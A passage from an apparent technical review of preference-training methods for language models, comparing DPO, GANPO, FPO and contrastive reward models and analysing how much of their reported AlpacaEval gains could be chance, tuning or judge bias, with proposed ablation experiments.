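A reward model computes its score from the hidden-state vector at the end of a response, so a loss on that vector directly affects the reward head's input. A policy's output layer never uses a pooled response vector, and the policy has to choose the right word before a good answer and a bad one diverge.

GRM's fix also addresses a problem that DPO mostly avoids. It is designed to keep a randomly initialised head from distorting the model's hidden states. DPO adds no such head, because the policy keeps its original output layer throughout preference training. DPO can still damage the hidden states, but there is less damage for GRM's fix to correct.

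Even when a better reward model trains the policy, much of the improvement can get lost on the way. Nath and colleagues used their reward models to train policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and averaged the results over four runs:

| Benchmark | Before training | DPO | PPO, ordinary reward model | PPO, contrastive reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
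| MATH | 43.6 | 44.8 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| algebra222 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 70.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| ASDiv | 77.7 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| MAWPS | 93.5 | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| SVAMP | 79.6 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

The contrastive reward model gave the better policy on all seven benchmarks, by 1.7 points on average when weighted by benchmark size. On GSM8K and MATH, whose training problems supplied most of the data, DPO did almost as well. On the other five, DPO made the policy worse, while PPO with the contrastive reward model improved it or left it about the same.

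That is encouraging evidence of transfer, but the contrastive loss was on the reward model, and the policy had no representation loss. Nath and colleagues suggest that the gain was modest because another model had written the solutions in the reward model's training data. The same mismatch arises when a policy trains on fixed preference pairs, as in FPO and GANPO.

### How much of a win rate is chance

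Most of the direct evidence about policies consists of win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts. If each prompt is an independent trial that the policy wins or loses, a win rate $p$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{805}}$$

The 27.8% win rate that DPO achieved with Gemma2-2B has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The difference between two such win rates from separate sets of prompts would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is larger than any of GANPO's gains over DPO.

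Both policies answer the same prompts, however, and that can make the comparison much tighter. Some prompts are easy to win and others are nearly hopeless for either policy. When both policies win or both lose, the prompt adds nothing to the difference between them. Only prompts with different verdicts count. If $d$ is the share of such prompts and $g$ is the gain, the standard error of the gain is

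$$\sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{805}}$$

Suppose the verdicts differ on 20% of prompts. The standard error is then 1.6 points. If they differ on only 5%, it is 0.8. The last column below gives the largest share of differing verdicts at which each of GANPO's gains would still reach the usual 5% level of statistical significance:

| Model and preference loss | Gain, in points | Standard error without pairing | Differing verdicts at most |
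|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, DPO | 1.90 | 2.3 | 7.6% |
| Gemma2-2B, SimPO | 0.71 | 2.4 | 1.1% |
| Llama3-8B, DPO | 1.53 | 2.3 | 4.9% |
| Llama3-8B, SimPO | 2.17 | 2.5 | 9.9% |

Those shares look hard to achieve. Jiang and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 for Gemma and 0.9 for Llama, so even two sets of answers from the same policy would probably get different verdicts on a fair number of prompts. Averaging the verdicts over several answers per prompt would reduce this noise.

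The calculation is approximate. The judge's verdicts are weighted, so a close comparison can count as something between a win and a loss, which usually makes the true standard error smaller. The length-controlled figures also come from a statistical adjustment that has its own error. The published averages aren't enough to settle the question, but anyone with the verdicts for each prompt could settle it in a few minutes.

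All four of GANPO's gains are positive, which is some evidence of a real effect. If GANPO had no effect and the four experiments were independent, all four would be positive one time in 16. The experiments share prompts, training data and a judge, so the real chance is higher. All eight of CLIPO's differences are positive, which is harder to explain as luck, though those experiments overlap too.

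FPO's win rates come from direct comparisons with other trained models, so they are already paired. Its highest length-controlled win rate against a preference-trained model is 51.7%, just under one standard error above 50%.

### Other explanations for a real gain

A gain too large to be explained by chance in the test prompts could still come from a lucky training run, because runs of the same method differ in data order and other random choices. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a simpler version of CSPF had a standard deviation of 0.66 points over three runs on outside data, nearly five times the 0.14 points that the extra losses added. Jiang and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor standard errors for GANPO, whereas the results for CRAFT and for Nath and colleagues' policies are averages over several runs.

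Tuning can also produce a gain. Jiang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in every DPO experiment. GANPO adds a second restraint on the policy, so DPO with a different $\beta$ might have achieved part of the improvement. They also compared three kinds of discriminator on AlpacaEval, and the main result comes from the best one. If three equally good methods have independent errors of the same size, the highest-scoring one will look better than it is by about 0.85 standard errors on average. However, they used the same weight for GANPO's loss in all experiments, so the gains don't depend on choosing the weight separately for each model.

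Comparisons also need to control for extra computation, since TI-DPO and GANPO combined with SimPO both take much longer to train than the methods they build on. A fair baseline would have the same total training time, which could be used for more data, more tuning or several runs to choose from.

It is also unclear how the gains change with model size. FPO's lead over DPO was smaller with the 9B model than with the 2B model. From 2B to 8B, GANPO's gain fell with DPO and rose with SimPO. Yang and colleagues did not test GRM on models above 10B because of limited computing power. With differences this small, two sizes per method are too few to show a trend.

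Length is a less likely explanation for GANPO's gains, since its answers were about as long as those of the baselines. Jiang and colleagues also sorted AlpacaEval answers by length and found that DPO's win rate fell for longer answers while GANPO's held up. This result is hard to interpret because each policy determines the length of its own answers, so the two policies' long answers may be to different prompts.

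The choice of judge probably matters more. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, the dataset used to train the RAHF, FPO and GANPO policies, and versions of GPT-4 also judged their AlpacaEval answers. A method that learns GPT-4's preferences more closely will score higher on this test, even where people don't share those preferences, such as for a particular layout or tone. The comparison with DPO is fair because DPO had the same training data. But the results measure agreement with GPT-4, and only a human evaluation, like the one for RAHF, can show whether people also prefer the answers.

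### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would train one policy with a good output-level loss and a representation loss, then compare it with versions that each lack one possible cause of the gain:

| Comparison | What an equally good result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Output-level loss alone, with the same tuning budget and computing time | Tuning or extra computation explains the gain |
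| Output-level loss plus a term that raises the chosen response's probability | A simpler term on the outputs is enough |
| Representation loss with shuffled labels | The preference labels in that loss don't matter |
| Representation loss along random directions | Any disturbance of similar strength would do |

The version with shuffled labels should swap chosen and rejected at random only in the representation loss and keep the correct labels in the DPO term. The loss along random directions should produce gradients of the same average size as the real one, because otherwise it might fail simply because it is weaker. For FPO, replacing the learned features with random ones would be the closer equivalent.

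The researchers should give every version the same number of tuning runs, say 20, pick the best settings on separate validation data, and then run the final test once.

Detecting a small gain takes more prompts than AlpacaEval has. If the true gain is 1.5 points and the verdicts differ on 20% of prompts, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level requires about 7,000 prompts. If results also vary by one point from run to run, each version must be trained eight times to reduce that part of the standard error to half a point.

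Ranking held-out pairs takes much less compute, because the policy only processes existing answers. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is at most half a percentage point. Some pairs should come from the same source as the training data and others from different annotators and subjects. Each pair also needs a reworded version that keeps the meaning of both answers but changes their vocabulary, ideally so that the worse answer now shares more words with the prompt. For the question about the sky, the chosen answer could be "Short wavelengths bounce off gas molecules more than long ones" and the rejected one "The sky is blue because the sky reflects the ocean". People should check that the better answer is still better after the rewording.

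To test stability under label noise, the researchers could flip 20% and 40% of the training labels, using the same flipped labels for both losses, and measure accuracy on clean pairs. They should repeat this with a consistent bias, such as labelling the longer answer as chosen in a fifth of the pairs, because a representation loss might resist random errors but still amplify the bias.

These comparisons would show whether the representation loss improves the policy, but not whether it does so by changing the hidden states in the intended way. Testing that requires intervening on the hidden states. The researchers could use training pairs to find the directions along which the new policy separates chosen from rejected responses more than the DPO policy does. They could then remove those directions from the new policy's hidden states, both while it ranks held-out pairs and while it writes answers.

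One way to test whether the contrastive loss helps by separating the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses is to remove the directions along which it separates them. If the policy's advantage over DPO then disappears, but survives the removal of random directions of the same size, the added separation is probably responsible. If the policy loses its advantage in ranking but still writes better answers, the two improvements have different causes. If little changes, the contrastive loss may have helped in some other way, such as by limiting how far the rest of the policy moved during training.
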